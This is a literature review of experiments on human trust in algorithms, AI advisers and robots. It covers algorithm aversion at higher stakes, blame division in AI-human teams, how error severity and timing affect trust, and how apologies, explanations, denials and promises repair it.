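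To look for other explanations, Filiz and colleagues split the six services into two groups of three in all ten possible ways. Only the split by gravity gave a statistically significant difference (p < .05), but the split by how established the technology was came close (p = .056). With 22 to 25 students per service, the experiment was too small to separate these two explanations clearly.

The researchers also used each student's own rating of gravity, from 0 to 10. Each extra point was associated with a 3.9 percentage point lower chance of choosing the algorithm. They argue that this result holds regardless of the service, but the ratings depended partly on which service a student saw, so other differences between the services could still affect the result. It is also unclear what students were rating, since they gave choosing recipes an average of 7.9, not far below the 8.7 for criminal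 cases.

### The same decision with more to lose

In spring 2024, Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues asked 150 students to imagine choosing an adviser for the same complicated business decision (*Algorithm aversion depending on the consequences of a decision*, 2026). They could choose a management consultant who was right 60% of the time or a computer program that was right 70% of the time, and they earned €1 for a success. The researchers told half the students that a bad decision would slightly reduce the company's profits, and the other half that it could destroy the company.

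The students who chose the less accurate consultant were:

| | Minor consequences | Serious consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Business students | 6 of 52 (12%) | 17 of 47 (36%) |
| Other students | 7 of 23 (30%) | 6 of 28 (21%) |
| All students | 13 of 75 (17%) | 23 of 75 (31%) |

Across all students, the difference was just short of statistical significance (p = .056). The results are compatible with anything from almost no effect to an increase of about 27 percentage points. The researchers had predicted the direction of the difference, so it would have been defensible to use a one-sided test, which gives a p-value of about .03.

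The paper treats the hypothesis as confirmed, mainly because the result for business students was much stronger (p = .008). It suggests that these students were more familiar with this kind of decision. But the other 51 students chose the consultant less often when the consequences were serious. Severity may affect only people who know the setting well, or the difference between faculties may be due in large part to chance. The second group was too small to tell.

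The serious version increased both the potential harm and the promised improvement in profits if the decision succeeded. The students were also protecting an imaginary company rather than themselves, since their own €1 was the same in both versions.

An earlier experiment by Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova, which Filiz and colleagues describe, found that the severity of harm had no effect on how strongly participants demanded improvements to an algorithm. Participants read about people whom the algorithm had harmed, for example by wrongly denying them a loan or a job. But reacting to a mistake is different from choosing an adviser beforehand, so both findings could be right.

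### Other reasons to prefer a human

The most serious decisions often have other features that make people reluctant to use algorithms. *Let the Machine Decide* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019) summarises six experiments with more than 56,000 people. It reports that people trust algorithms less for consequential tasks, such as diagnosing a disease, but its main finding is that people were more willing to use algorithms for tasks that seemed to depend on measurable facts than for tasks that seemed to depend on intuition.

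In one experiment, Facebook users saw an advertisement for dating or financial advice from either a person or an algorithm. For dating, 2.1% clicked on the ad for the human adviser and 0.5% on the ad for the algorithm. For finance, the rates were 1.8% and 1.6%, which Boston University's summary of the work, *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2020), describes as no difference. People avoided the algorithm only for dating, even though bad financial advice can cost someone their savings and a bad date usually wastes only an evening.

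Castelo and colleagues also varied subjectivity within a single task, predicting the value of a stock index. When the researchers described stock prices as driven by feelings and intuition, people relied on an algorithm about half as much as when they described prices as driven by numbers (0.22 against 0.41 on their measure of reliance). The gap nearly disappeared (0.36 against 0.40) among people who had read that algorithms can create art and understand emotions. The money at risk was the same throughout, so people's beliefs about what an algorithm can do may matter a great deal even when severity does not change.

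A related explanation is that people want an adviser to treat them as individuals. MIT Sloan describes a meta-analysis of more than 160 studies, which found that people tend to prefer AI when they consider it more capable than humans and the task needs no personalisation. Medicine is both serious and personal, so a patient who insists on a human doctor may be worried about dying, or may just think that a program will ignore something unusual about them.

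People may also want a decision maker with good moral judgement. In an experiment on ethical decisions, participants considered a human expert more morally trustworthy than an AI but less capable (Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues, 2022, *Capable but Amoral?*). Somebody with both beliefs could sensibly let the AI choose a recipe and ask the human to assess a criminal case. In the first experiment by Filiz and colleagues, those choices would look like an effect of severity.

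Reluctance to use algorithms in serious matters is not necessarily a sign of ignorance. Marmolejo-Ramos, Marrone and colleagues, in *Factors Influencing Trust in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, studied 1,921 people in 20 countries. Those who understood statistics better trusted algorithms less in high-stakes scenarios, but more in low-stakes scenarios where the algorithm was familiar. Perhaps they were more aware of how a model can fail on an unusual case. The study measured statistical knowledge rather than teaching it, so another difference between participants could explain the pattern.

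In a survey reported in *Position* (2026), people said that most qualities of an AI system affected their trust more in high-stakes uses than in low-stakes ones. The examples they gave were mostly medical for high stakes and mostly films and food for low stakes. People who demand more of an AI in serious matters will reject it more often, but they may demand more of human experts too. Higher demands lead people to prefer the human only if those demands are stricter for the AI or harder for it to meet.

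One such demand is for control. AIhub's *benefits and control influence the acceptance of automated decision making* (2023) reports a study of more than 1,000 people who considered using an algorithm for dating or for buying shares. They were more willing to let it choose shares if they could see its choices before it invested the money. This is reasonable because a person who can stop a bad purchase has less to lose from the algorithm's mistakes. Filiz and colleagues didn't let students check the algorithm's decisions first, so those who wanted protection against a serious mistake could only choose the human.

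### Whether people still avoid AI

Many of these results concern older systems. Castelo and colleagues published theirs in 2019, and Filiz and colleagues ran their first experiment in 2020, before chatbots came into general use. Even the 2024 experiment described only a "specialized computer program" that participants could not try or talk to, so their choices reflected general ideas about computers.

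Attitudes may have changed since then. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) combines 440 results from 76,142 people over two decades and finds a small average aversion to AI, of about 0.2 standard deviations. It argues that this aversion depends strongly on context, is changing quickly, and often results from how researchers study it. Responses were more negative in high-stakes areas such as transport and public safety. But they were also especially negative towards robots, and people may well picture a moving machine when they think about AI in transport, so the high stakes may not fully explain the result there.

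In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025), participants judged answers to objective and subjective economics questions, with varying information about whether a human or an algorithm had written each answer. They did not systematically favour the human answers. The researcher had preregistered the experiment, recording the plan in advance, which makes the null result more credible. However, a poor answer to an economics question harms nobody, so people might still prefer a human doctor to an algorithm, because medical errors can cause serious harm.

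The 2024 experiment is therefore the best recent evidence that severity itself affects the choice, but it is only suggestive. A stronger experiment would let people use a current AI, show them its track record, and vary how badly a mistake would harm the patient while keeping the medical task the same.

### How people see an expert whom an AI corrects

People sometimes cannot choose their adviser. A patient usually gets whichever technician is on duty and whatever software the hospital has bought, and has to judge both by watching them work.

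In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) asked 157 people to play students planning a course schedule with a human advisor. In some conversations, the advisor missed that the student had picked an invalid course. Depending on the group, the advisor then found the problem in a rule book, asked an AI to check, or received a warning from an AI that monitored the conversation. The final schedule was always correct.

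In a second paper from September 2026, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) applied the same design to medicine. They showed 166 people a video of an ultrasound scan for blood clots in the leg and asked them to imagine being the patient. The technician made either no errors or two, such as losing sight of the vein. The correction came from a reference book, an AI that the technician consulted, or an automatic AI monitor. Again, every scan ended successfully.

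In the two sets of data combined, errors lowered all eight ratings of the human expert. Overall trust fell from 79 to 68 on a scale of 1 to 100, and willingness to use the same expert again fell from 5.6 to 4.6 out of 7. People gave these lower ratings even though every mistake was caught before it could do harm.

The fall did not differ significantly between advising and medicine. The studies could have missed a modest difference, but there was no sign that a medical setting made people much harsher.

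Trust in the AI hardly changed when the expert made errors. In the ultrasound study, people rated the automatic AI's trustworthiness at 5.4 out of 7 when it had errors to correct and 5.1 when it did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Kim and colleagues had expected a visible AI check to shift some credit from the advisor to the AI.

This is less strange than it may seem, because the AI never erred in these experiments, while the human did. In the ultrasound study, the AI was correct both when it caught the technician's error and when it confirmed that the scan was good. Catching an error is still somewhat better evidence of skill, since a useless device that approved every scan would also have been right when the technician made no mistakes. However, the patients had no independent way to judge a scan, so they may not have given this difference much weight.

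The two fields did differ in how the use of AI affected the expert's reputation. These are the average ratings of the human's expertise, out of 7:

| | No AI | Expert asks the AI | AI monitors automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic advising | 5.9 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Ultrasound | 4.6 | 5.0 | 5.7 |

In medicine, people thought a technician more expert when an AI monitored the scan than when the technician worked without AI or asked it for help. In advising, the corresponding differences were small enough to be due to chance. The difference between the two fields was still significant after the researchers corrected for testing eight outcomes (p = .015).

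Comments from a few participants suggest a reason. Some saw a technician who asked the AI for help as unsure or inexperienced, while others thought this was careful and honest. The commenters tended to describe automatic monitoring as a routine safeguard. Participants were also divided about using the technician again. Among the 27 who saw a technician consult the AI and make no errors, 14 gave a rating of 6 or 7, and seven gave a 1 or 2.

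Kim and colleagues warn that their studies do not show that higher stakes make people want an AI to supervise the expert. The studies differed in format as well as subject. People in the advising study clicked through an interactive conversation, while those in the ultrasound study watched a video. The technician without an AI stopped twice to consult a book, even when the scan was fine. Looking up a course rule is an ordinary part of an advisor's job, but a patient may be alarmed to see a technician consult a manual during a scan. The automatic AI removed those pauses, which alone could have made the technician look more competent.

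The researchers could test the effect of severity by keeping the same ultrasound video and changing only the stated purpose of the scan. They would tell one group that a missed clot could be fatal and the other that the scan was practice for a training course.

### Dividing the blame

Kim and colleagues suggest that people still held the human responsible, but they measured trust, not responsibility. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, asked about responsibility directly in four experiments with 1,801 people in total.

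The second experiment, which varied the severity of the harm, gave 602 people a story about a bank employee who processed loan applications with either an AI system or a human colleague. An investigation had found the team at fault, but nobody knew which member had caused the problem. In the serious version, the team had falsified clients' financial information and lent them more than they could repay. In the minor version, it had put the wrong file numbers on applications, and another team had to work overtime to correct them.

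Participants divided responsibility between the two team members on sliders from 0 to 100, where 100 meant that the first employee was fully responsible. The averages were:

| | Paired with an AI | Paired with a human | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsified information | 64.6 | 51.4 | 13.2 |
| Wrong file numbers | 65.0 | 53.8 | 11.1 |

People gave the employee more of the responsibility when the partner was an AI. This increase was similar for both kinds of harm, with the two differences in the last column only 2 points apart. Allowing for chance, serious harm could have made the increase up to about 8 points larger or 4 points smaller, so the experiment rules out a large effect of severity but not a small one.

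The averages don't show how much people disagreed. With two humans, most people stayed fairly close to an even split, as they had no reason to single out either. Answers varied much more when an AI was involved, particularly in the serious version, where the standard deviation was 22.7 points with an AI and 10.8 with two humans. Some people must have put nearly all of the responsibility on the employee, and others most of it on the AI.

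Nyilasy and colleagues think the main reason is that people see an AI as less autonomous, meaning less free to choose what it does. Ratings of autonomy statistically accounted for a little under half of the effect. However, participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so those who had just blamed the employee might have rated the employee as more autonomous to justify that answer. A better test would vary how much freedom participants were told the AI had and measure whether blame changed.

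In the other three experiments, participants who imagined being on the loan team also took on 7 to 10 points more responsibility themselves when their partner was an AI. This counts against the idea that people defer to AI because it will share the blame, since by these results an AI would take a smaller share than a colleague. However, people may not realise this when they accept the advice, and all four experiments used imaginary mistakes at a bank.

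The sliders measured only how people divided responsibility, not how much blame they assigned in total. Most people would want a harsher punishment for falsifying accounts than for misnumbering files. But if participants blamed both team members twice as much for the falsified accounts, the split would stay the same and the sliders would show no effect. Participants also could not assign responsibility to the bank's managers or to the company that built the AI.

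The two stories also differed in intention, since falsifying someone's finances is usually deliberate. The researchers checked whether participants remembered what the team had done, but not how serious they thought it was. It is still striking that neither the greater harm nor the apparent dishonesty changed the split much.

### Why choice, perception and blame can respond differently

Suppose a doctor can ask either a colleague or an AI about the dose of a drug. If the drug is more dangerous, several concerns may matter more in that choice, such as whether the adviser will notice something unusual about the patient. If the doctor later makes a mistake and the AI catches it, the patient learns something about the doctor's skill, but a misread chart is about equally strong evidence about that skill whether the drug is dangerous or mild. If nobody catches an error and the hospital has to divide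 the blame, it will ask who could have prevented the mistake, and a more dangerous drug does not give the AI any more control over the decision.

Severity can even change the choice *because* it leaves the division of blame alone. To see how, take the success rates from the experiments by Filiz and colleagues and the shares of responsibility for falsified information from Nyilasy and colleagues. Suppose a manager expects to bear 65% of the blame for a failure when working with an AI and 51% when working with a human consultant. The AI fails 30% of the time and the consultant 40%. The manager's expected blame, as a share of the full blame for one failure, is then:

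- with the AI: 0.30 × 0.65 ≈ 0.20
- with the consultant: 0.40 × 0.51 ≈ 0.20

The AI fails a quarter less often than the consultant, but the manager can expect almost the same blame whichever they choose. If the AI failed 35% of the time, choosing the consultant would be safer for the manager but worse for the company.

When a mistake would be minor, the blame is too small to matter, and the manager will probably choose whichever adviser is cheaper or more accurate. But when a mistake could destroy the company, blame may matter more than everything else, and the manager might switch to the consultant, even though blame would be divided the same way as before and the manager's opinion of the AI's accuracy has not changed.

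This is only an illustration, because a rating on a slider is not the same as losing a job. Fear of blame also cannot fully explain the choices in the experiments by Filiz and colleagues, where no one was going to blame the students, although they may have chosen as they would at work. Researchers could test the idea by repeating the 2024 experiment and telling half of the students that they would have to defend their choice to a panel if it failed. If fear of blame partly explains why people prefer a human in serious matters, severity should affect these students' choices more.

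## How the severity of an error affects the loss of trust

The severity of a possible error seems mainly to affect how much people check an AI's work. An error that has already happened can also change what they believe about the AI, because it is evidence of how the AI performs. For example, a doctor who catches an AI assistant proposing ten times the right dose learns that it can make errors that large.

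### What people can learn from an error

Suppose the file-server assistant has made one mistake in 100 sessions. The simplest estimate of its error rate is 1%, whether it deleted an old lunch menu or a folder of signed contracts. But the average time lost per session is 0.1 minutes if the mistake took 10 minutes to fix, and an hour if it took 100 hours. An administrator who saw the more serious mistake should check the assistant's work more in future and may reasonably think its mistakes are worse than expected, but has no reason to expect them more often.

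Severe errors are often also better evidence of poor ability. Deleting a folder labelled "Signed contracts" suggests that the assistant does not understand its job, while deleting one of two nearly identical drafts is a slip many people would make.

The harm an error causes can depend on luck. Suppose the assistant deletes the same folder at two firms, and only one has a backup. The firm without a backup suffers far more, but both have the same evidence about how the assistant behaves. If people there lose more trust, they are reacting to the outcome and not to what the assistant did.

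Researchers have considered three accounts of how errors affect trust. On a graded account, worse errors reduce trust more. On a threshold account, any error that people notice reduces trust by about the same amount. On a combined account, severity matters only in combination with other factors, such as the error's timing and setting.

### One error among 14 images

*How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of all three. In the study, 364 participants worked with an AI that classified images, some playing military operators looking for security risks and others playing social media moderators looking for images harmful to children.

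Each participant saw 14 images. For most participants, the AI made exactly one mistake, flagging something harmless as dangerous. The mistake was severe or mild, and it came first, last or at a random point. The other participants saw no mistakes. To choose the images, the researchers had asked 117 other people which mistakes seemed severe. At the end, participants rated their trust in the AI from 1 to 5.

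Average trust was lower in the severe groups (3.03) than in the mild groups (3.27, p = .039). One participant wrote that the AI "'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one". The timing of the mistake mattered more than its severity. Trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe mistake came last, compared with 3.35 when a mild one did.

In the main analysis, Freel and colleagues also sorted people who saw no mistakes into severe and mild groups, although the label could not affect them. When they left these people out, severity (p = .043) and timing (p = .047) still had significant effects, but the interaction between the two was no longer significant (p = .08).

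The size of the severity effect is uncertain. The paper gives a partial eta squared of .04 for severity, for timing and for their combination, but these figures do not all match its F statistics. Partial eta squared follows from F and its two degrees of freedom:

F × df₁ / (F × df₁ + df₂)

Severity had a small effect, with an effect size of about .012 calculated from F(1, 348) = 4.28. The same formula gives .056 for timing and .036 for the combination of severity and timing.

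The mistake could instead be in the F statistic. The paper's pairwise comparisons imply that ratings within a group had a standard deviation of about 0.6. A gap of 0.24 points would then normally give an F of about 14 and a partial eta squared of about .04. In either case, severity changed trust by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

Freel and colleagues also conclude that people forgave severe late mistakes more readily in the social media setting than in the military one. Their results do not show this. The setting had no significant effect overall, and it did not significantly change the effects of severity or timing. The conclusion rests on comparing people who saw a severe mistake last with people in the same setting who saw none:

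| | Fall in trust | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Military | 0.85 | .0003 |
| Social media | 0.55 | .34 |

A severe late mistake may have reduced trust by the same amount in both settings. Only one of the two falls is significant, but they differ by 0.3 points, with a margin of error of about 0.5 either way. The p-values are also heavily adjusted, apparently for all 120 possible pairs of the 16 groups. Without that adjustment, the social media result would have a p-value of about .003.

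Mild mistakes seem to have reduced trust very little. In the military setting, people who saw a mild mistake last trusted the AI slightly more than people who saw no mistake, presumably by chance. This counts against the threshold account, unless some participants missed the mild mistakes or agreed with the AI. Mistakes that seem severe may also be easier to spot.

The timing result may partly reflect when Freel and colleagues measured trust. Participants gave their only rating just after the last image, which tends to make late errors look worse and left the AI no chance to regain trust after a late mistake. In the driving simulator study, where researchers asked about trust soon after each failure, early and late failures lowered trust by similar amounts.

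### Damage to property and danger to people

The cost of the damage is a poor guide to how severe people think an error is. *Personal Safety is More Important Than Cost of Damage During Robot Failure* (2017) reports that people rated a robot's failure as worse when it involved falling drinking glasses, which can break and cut someone, than when a far more expensive laptop fell.

Rossi, Dautenhahn and colleagues (2018), in *The impact of peoples’ personal dispositions and personalities on their trust*, asked 50 people to rate 20 possible errors by a home robot from 1 (small) to 7 (big). Some of the average ratings were:

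| Error | Rating |
|---|---|
| Puts your phone in the toaster to charge it | 6.2 |
| Reveals your private information to a visitor | 6.1 |
| Leaves your hamster outside in the cold | 5.6 |
| Puts leftover food in the washing machine | 5.6 |
| Brings a dishwasher tablet instead of a painkiller | 5.3 |
| Knocks over a beautiful vase | 3.9 |
| Hands you the wrong puzzle piece | 2.6 |

Participants rated a breach of privacy as almost as severe as a fire hazard, and much more severe than a broken vase. They rated an error with a dishwasher tablet, which could poison someone, as slightly less severe than leftovers in the washing machine. Perhaps they assumed they would notice the tablet before swallowing it. Among those who gave their own examples, 60% described small errors as ones that could be undone or that the robot could take care of.

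These ratings show what people call severe, but not how much trust they would lose. To find that out, Morales, Carter and colleagues, in *Interaction Needs and Opportunities for Failing Robots*, staged failures with a real robot at Carnegie Mellon University. Each of 64 participants stood across a table from Baxter, a large red industrial robot, while it packed 11 items of shopping. Baxter failed three times:

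- It put the participant at apparent risk, either by throwing a foam potato past their shoulder or by waving a cereal box close to them.
- It damaged the shopping, either by crushing a bag of crisps or by pushing the whole grocery bag off the table.
- It struggled to pick up a small box, which gave the participant a chance to help.

Afterwards, people who had seen the whole bag fall gave Baxter lower ratings on three questions, each out of 10:

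| | Crushed crisps | Bag on the floor |
|---|---|---|
| Can you predict what it will do? | 6.4 | 5.4 |
| Can you count on it to do its job? | 6.5 | 5.3 |
| Do you have faith that it will cope in future? | 5.4 | 4.1 |

However, when the researchers asked directly how much people trusted the robot overall, the two groups did not differ significantly.

In *Failure Is an Option*, an earlier thesis on the same experiment, Morales Garza (2018) combined these four questions into one trust score. The score was 5.9 after the crushed crisps and 4.9 after the fallen bag (p = .03), and Morales Garza concluded that the data largely confirm that extreme failures damage trust. The later paper treats its statistics as informative but not conclusive. This more cautious reading is better because each of the 16 combinations of conditions had only four people, and the researchers tested many questions.

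Dropping the bag was also stronger evidence of incompetence than crushing the crisps. A robot that crushes crisps may only need a gentler grip, but one that sweeps the shopping onto the floor seems unable to locate the bag. People could reasonably doubt its future performance even if nothing in the bag had broken.

The experiment is the closest test so far of whether the kind of harm matters, but every participant saw both danger to a person and damage to property, so it cannot show which reduces trust more. It can only compare failures of the same kind, which were a thrown potato and a waved box for danger, and crushed crisps and a fallen bag for damage. The two dangerous failures had similar effects on trust in Baxter. Participants took them seriously enough that 53 of the 64 visibly moved away.

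*Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026) reports that Garcia and colleagues found trust fell more steeply when a moving robot entered people's personal space than when it stopped abruptly or took a corner badly. This fits the idea that people care especially about threats to themselves, but trust may also have fallen because the robot seemed rude.

Morales and colleagues also recorded one behaviour, whether people helped Baxter when it struggled with the small box. When this happened before any other failure, 26 of 32 people helped (81%), compared with 19 of 32 (59%) when it happened after the dangerous and damaging failures. The reported p-value of .0497 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about .10. Among people who had already seen the other failures, 12 of 16 helped after the crushed crisps and 7 of 16 after the fallen bag.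 This difference could also be due to chance.

A refusal to help does not necessarily mean distrust of the robot's ability. One participant was ready to dodge more projectiles, and another wanted to see what would happen next. Only 17 of the 64 participants fully believed the failures were accidents. Many of the others thought the researchers had planned them, so they may have blamed the robot less than a shopper would.

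### Bad outcomes that cost little trust

Two experiments produced results that are hard to reconcile with the graded account. In *Take One For the Team* (van Waveren, Carter and Leite, 2019), each participant worked with a remotely controlled robot to get out of an escape room. At the end, the robot either followed the participant's instructions correctly, failed in a way that still let them escape, or failed in a way that lost the game.

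The three groups did not differ in how competent or warm they rated the robot, or in how uncomfortable it made them. This does not fit the threshold account either, because on that account both failures should have led to lower ratings than no mistake. The one significant difference was unexpected, with people having less faith in how the robot would cope with future escape rooms after the failure that did *not* lose the game.

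Participants' comments suggest that those who lost may have blamed the team or themselves more. If so, a worse outcome can protect the robot's reputation by making people ask what they did wrong. In the bank experiments, too, people who imagined working with an AI took on more of the responsibility. But losing a game is a mild harm, and few people would blame themselves so readily if a robot injured somebody.

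*Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (Violette, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used bets instead of trust ratings. Its 326 participants watched videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic bottle in the rubbish. Before each video, they bet $2 of their payment on either the robot or a coin toss, and said how confident they were. The two answers were combined into a score from −5 (very confident in the coin) to +5 (very confident in the robot).

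After a single failure, the score changed as follows:

| What the robot did | Average change |
|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle without gripping it | −3.4 |
| Froze for 15 seconds, then gave up | −2.5 |
| Put a marker pen in a mug | −1.7 |
| Threw away a stapler | −0.7 |
| Threw away a reusable flask | +0.2 |

People lost less confidence in a robot that threw away a stapler or a good flask than in one that failed to pick up an empty bottle, even though the first error did more damage. The differences between the five failures were just short of significance after correction for multiple tests (corrected p = .068), so the exact order is uncertain.

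Part of the explanation is that 42% of participants thought the robot had succeeded when it threw away the flask. A robot that picks up the wrong object also shows that it can pick things up. Participants were betting only on whether the robot would deal with the bottle next time, so they had no reason to care about a lost stapler. The stapler's owner might make the same bet and still refuse to have the robot in the office.

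### When errors repeat

People who work with an AI for months will see more than one error. Rossi and colleagues used an interactive story about living with a robot called Jace to test the effect of several errors, and analysed the answers of 154 people.

Jace performed ten tasks. In one version of the story, it did all of them correctly. In the other four, it got the first three and the last three wrong, and each set of three errors was either trivial or severe. Then a fire broke out in the kitchen, and participants chose whether to let Jace deal with it, deal with it themselves, put it out together with Jace, or leave and call the fire brigade.

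Choices differed between the versions (p = .001). People were especially likely to reject Jace's help when it had made severe errors at both the start and the end. When it had made only trivial errors, most chose to fight the fire with Jace. Jace made six errors in both of these versions, so the number of errors cannot explain the difference.

The type of error, rather than its severity, might explain the loss of trust. The severe errors included charging a phone in a toaster, and it makes sense to keep a robot that does this away from a fire, even if one trusts it with other tasks. A final task unrelated to fire or electricity would have better tested whether severe errors damage trust in general.

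The story experiment also gives little support for an effect of timing. Slightly more people trusted Jace when the severe errors came at the end than when they came at the start, but Rossi and colleagues found no significant association. *A matter of consequences* (Rossi, Dautenhahn and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless concludes that errors did more damage when they were severe and came at the beginning. That paper combines the story experiment with a study of six people who interacted with a physical robot over three weeks. *Evaluating people's perceptions of trust in a robot* (Rossi, Dautenhahn and colleagues, 2020) describes three weeks of meetings with a companion robot in a real house as exploratory, which is fair given that there were only six participants. Freel and colleagues found the lowest trust after late errors, so the evidence on timing conflicts.

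Tabatabaei and colleagues looked at whether the severity of one failure affects how people react to the next. Each of 54 people solved six tangram puzzles with a robot, which had to place four of the seven pieces in each. The robot failed in the second, fourth and sixth puzzles. It either froze for 15 seconds, put a triangle in the wrong place, or failed to grip a piece but carried on as if it had.

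Thirty-six people saw all three failures, and 18 saw the same failure three times. Those who saw all three ranked freezing as less severe than the other two, so the researchers treated freezing as mild and the others as severe.

Average trust was 6.7 out of 7 before any failure and 5.7 after the first. Severe failures led to lower trust than mild ones (p < .001). The severity of the previous failure had a smaller effect (p < .05), with people giving lower ratings after a failure if the one before it had been mild. Tabatabaei and colleagues suggest that people still expect the robot to do fairly well after a mild failure, so another failure surprises them more than it would after a severe one, when they already expect trouble.

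The researchers also conclude that a severe failure is especially damaging when it follows a mild one. This would require the severity of the previous failure to matter more when the current failure is severe, but that interaction was not significant (p = .19). The experiment was also poorly suited to detecting it. Freezing was the only mild failure, and people who saw all three kinds of failure saw it once, so only the six people who saw the robot freeze every time experienced consecutive mild failures.

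None of the failures could injure anyone or break anything. When participants called a failure severe, they often meant that it made the robot look incompetent or would cause trouble later in the puzzle. On the trust questionnaire, they rated how reliable, consistent, competent and skilled the robot seemed. These two judgements overlap so much that we would expect failures ranked as more severe to lead to lower trust.

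### Which account fits best

| | Graded | Threshold | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freel and colleagues | Fits, with a modest effect | Poor fit, as mild errors did little damage | Fits for timing, not shown for setting |
| Morales and colleagues | Fits three questions, but not overall trust | Overall trust fits, but no group saw zero failures | No clear effect of order on trust |
| van Waveren and colleagues | Does not fit | Does not fit | Not tested |
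| Rossi and colleagues, story | Fits when severe errors repeat | Poor fit | No significant effect of timing |
| Tabatabaei and colleagues | Fits | Poor fit | Previous failure matters, but the key test was not significant |
| Violette and colleagues | Does not fit if severity means damage | Poor fit | Not tested |

The threshold account has the least support, but it is hard to rule out because it applies only to errors that people notice. Participants may have overlooked mild errors in the image experiment, and many did not see the discarded flask as an error. Tabatabaei and colleagues also think their participants hardly noticed the freezing as a failure. The story about Jace is harder to explain this way, because an orange in place of a cup of coffee is hard to miss.

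The combined account is plausible for timing, because a system that fails early has time to perform well before anyone judges it. But one experiment in which a late, severe error produced the lowest rating is not enough to establish it. There is even less evidence for differences between settings. Freel and colleagues did not find a reliable difference between people playing a military operator and people playing a social media moderator, although military operators may well be less forgiving.

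The graded account fits the most results, but in most of them the worse error was also the clearer sign that the system was bad at its job. Violette and colleagues partly separated the two, and people bet based on what the robot seemed able to do rather than how much damage it did. People may therefore lose trust mainly because of what an error suggests about the system's ability. This would also explain why people on the higher virtual ramp checked their aid more but trusted it just as much.

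None of these experiments compared people who saw identical errors whose consequences clearly differed because of luck, as with the two firms that lost the same folder. The harm itself may therefore reduce trust too, especially when it is permanent or falls on a person. A doctor whose patient dies after an AI's mistake may never want to use the system again, even if another patient survived the same mistake because a nurse happened to notice it.

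Lower trust may also not change what people do. Freel and colleagues cite work by Parasuraman and colleagues in which people kept relying on an automated engine monitor after it had failed catastrophically in a simulation. Most of the experiments on severe errors ended after people reported how they felt about the system, so they did not measure whether anyone checked its next answer more carefully.

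## How trust recovers after minor and serious errors

People who keep working with a system after an error see how well it performs afterwards, and it may also offer them an apology, an explanation or a promise. Both later performance and these messages can restore trust, but they provide different kinds of evidence about the system.

### Recovery through good performance

In the driving simulator study, normal driving was enough to start restoring trust within seconds of a failure, although the car offered no apology.

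Suppose a careful doctor does not know whether an AI assistant is good and gets 1 dose in 100 wrong, or is poor and gets 1 in 5 wrong. The poor assistant is 20 times as likely to give a wrong dose, but the good one is only 0.99 / 0.80 ≈ 1.24 times as likely to give a correct dose. The doctor therefore needs to see about 14 correct doses to make up for one wrong dose, because 1.24 multiplied by itself 14 times is about 20.

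Now suppose the error is a tenfold overdose, which a good assistant proposes once in 10,000 doses and a poor one once in 100. The poor assistant is 100 times as likely to propose the overdose, but the good one is only 1.01 times as likely to propose a dose without this error. After one such overdose, the doctor would need to see about 460 doses without another to be as confident in the assistant as before.

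This may be one reason trust drops quickly and recovers slowly, a pattern noted in *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review of research on human-AI teams. If serious errors are rare, trust should take longer to recover after one, even for someone who holds no grudge. The experiments on trust repair are far too short to test this.

Good performance is weaker evidence of honesty or goodwill than of competence. An assistant that favours expensive drugs because its maker profits from them could still get every dose right.

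### What words can change

Esterwood and Robert (2022), in *A Literature Review of Trust Repair in HRI*, a review of human-robot interaction research, distinguish four main types of verbal repair. For the dosing assistant, these might be:

| Type | Example | What it might change |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | "I'm sorry I proposed the wrong dose." | Belief in the system's goodwill |
| Explanation | "I read a weight in pounds as kilograms." | Belief about its ability, for better or worse |
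| Denial | "The chart gave the wrong weight." | Who or what people blame |
| Promise | "I will check the units from now on." | Expectations of its future performance |

According to *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), researchers think apologies work by encouraging forgiveness, while explanations work by giving people information. *Denial and Empathy*, a study of trust between people, explains that a denial invites people to give the accused the benefit of the doubt. Many apologies combine several types of trust repair. *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* lists six possible components of an apology, including an explanation, an offer to repair the damage and a promise not to repeat the mistake.

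An apology or explanation is evidence that a system is trustworthy only if a trustworthy system is more likely to give it than an untrustworthy one. If a chatbot apologises after every complaint, its apology doesn't show whether anyone has fixed the fault. An explanation from a medical assistant can be more useful because a doctor can check it against the patient's chart, but the doctor may also learn from it that the assistant often ignores units.

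On average, verbal attempts to repair trust in robots do not help much. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) describes a meta-analysis by Esterwood and Robert covering 22 studies and 3,763 people. Attempting a repair worked better than making no attempt, but Esterwood called the effect so small that it was "not practically meaningful". Apologies and explanations worked best.

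Trust repairs with a small average effect could still have a larger effect after minor errors and none after serious ones. In their earlier review, Esterwood and Robert suggested that findings on repairs may conflict partly because some studies used more severe violations than others.

Different responses to a mistake can also affect different judgements of a robot. *Trust in Human Robot Interaction* reports that 326 people judged a guide robot more capable when it identified its mistake and said it would put things right than when it only apologised. But they found the robot more likeable when it only apologised, and that simple apology was the only response that made them more willing to use it.

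*WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) describes research in which trust fell more sharply after a robot broke a promise than after simpler repairs. A likely reason is that a broken promise casts doubt on the robot's honesty as well as its ability. Apologies, explanations and promises also became less effective as violations accumulated.

Results conflict on how well denial repairs trust. *Of first impressions, shattered trust, and apology* describes research between people in which apologies worked better after failures of competence and denials worked better after failures of integrity. With a robot, *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair* (2025) found that denials, promises and justifications all worked. But *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025) found that denial made people more uncomfortable than an apology or compensation did. Harris (2023), in *Alexa, how can I trust you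 again?*, found that people saw an AI's behaviour as more stable after a denial. If they think that behaviour caused the error, they have little reason to expect improvement.

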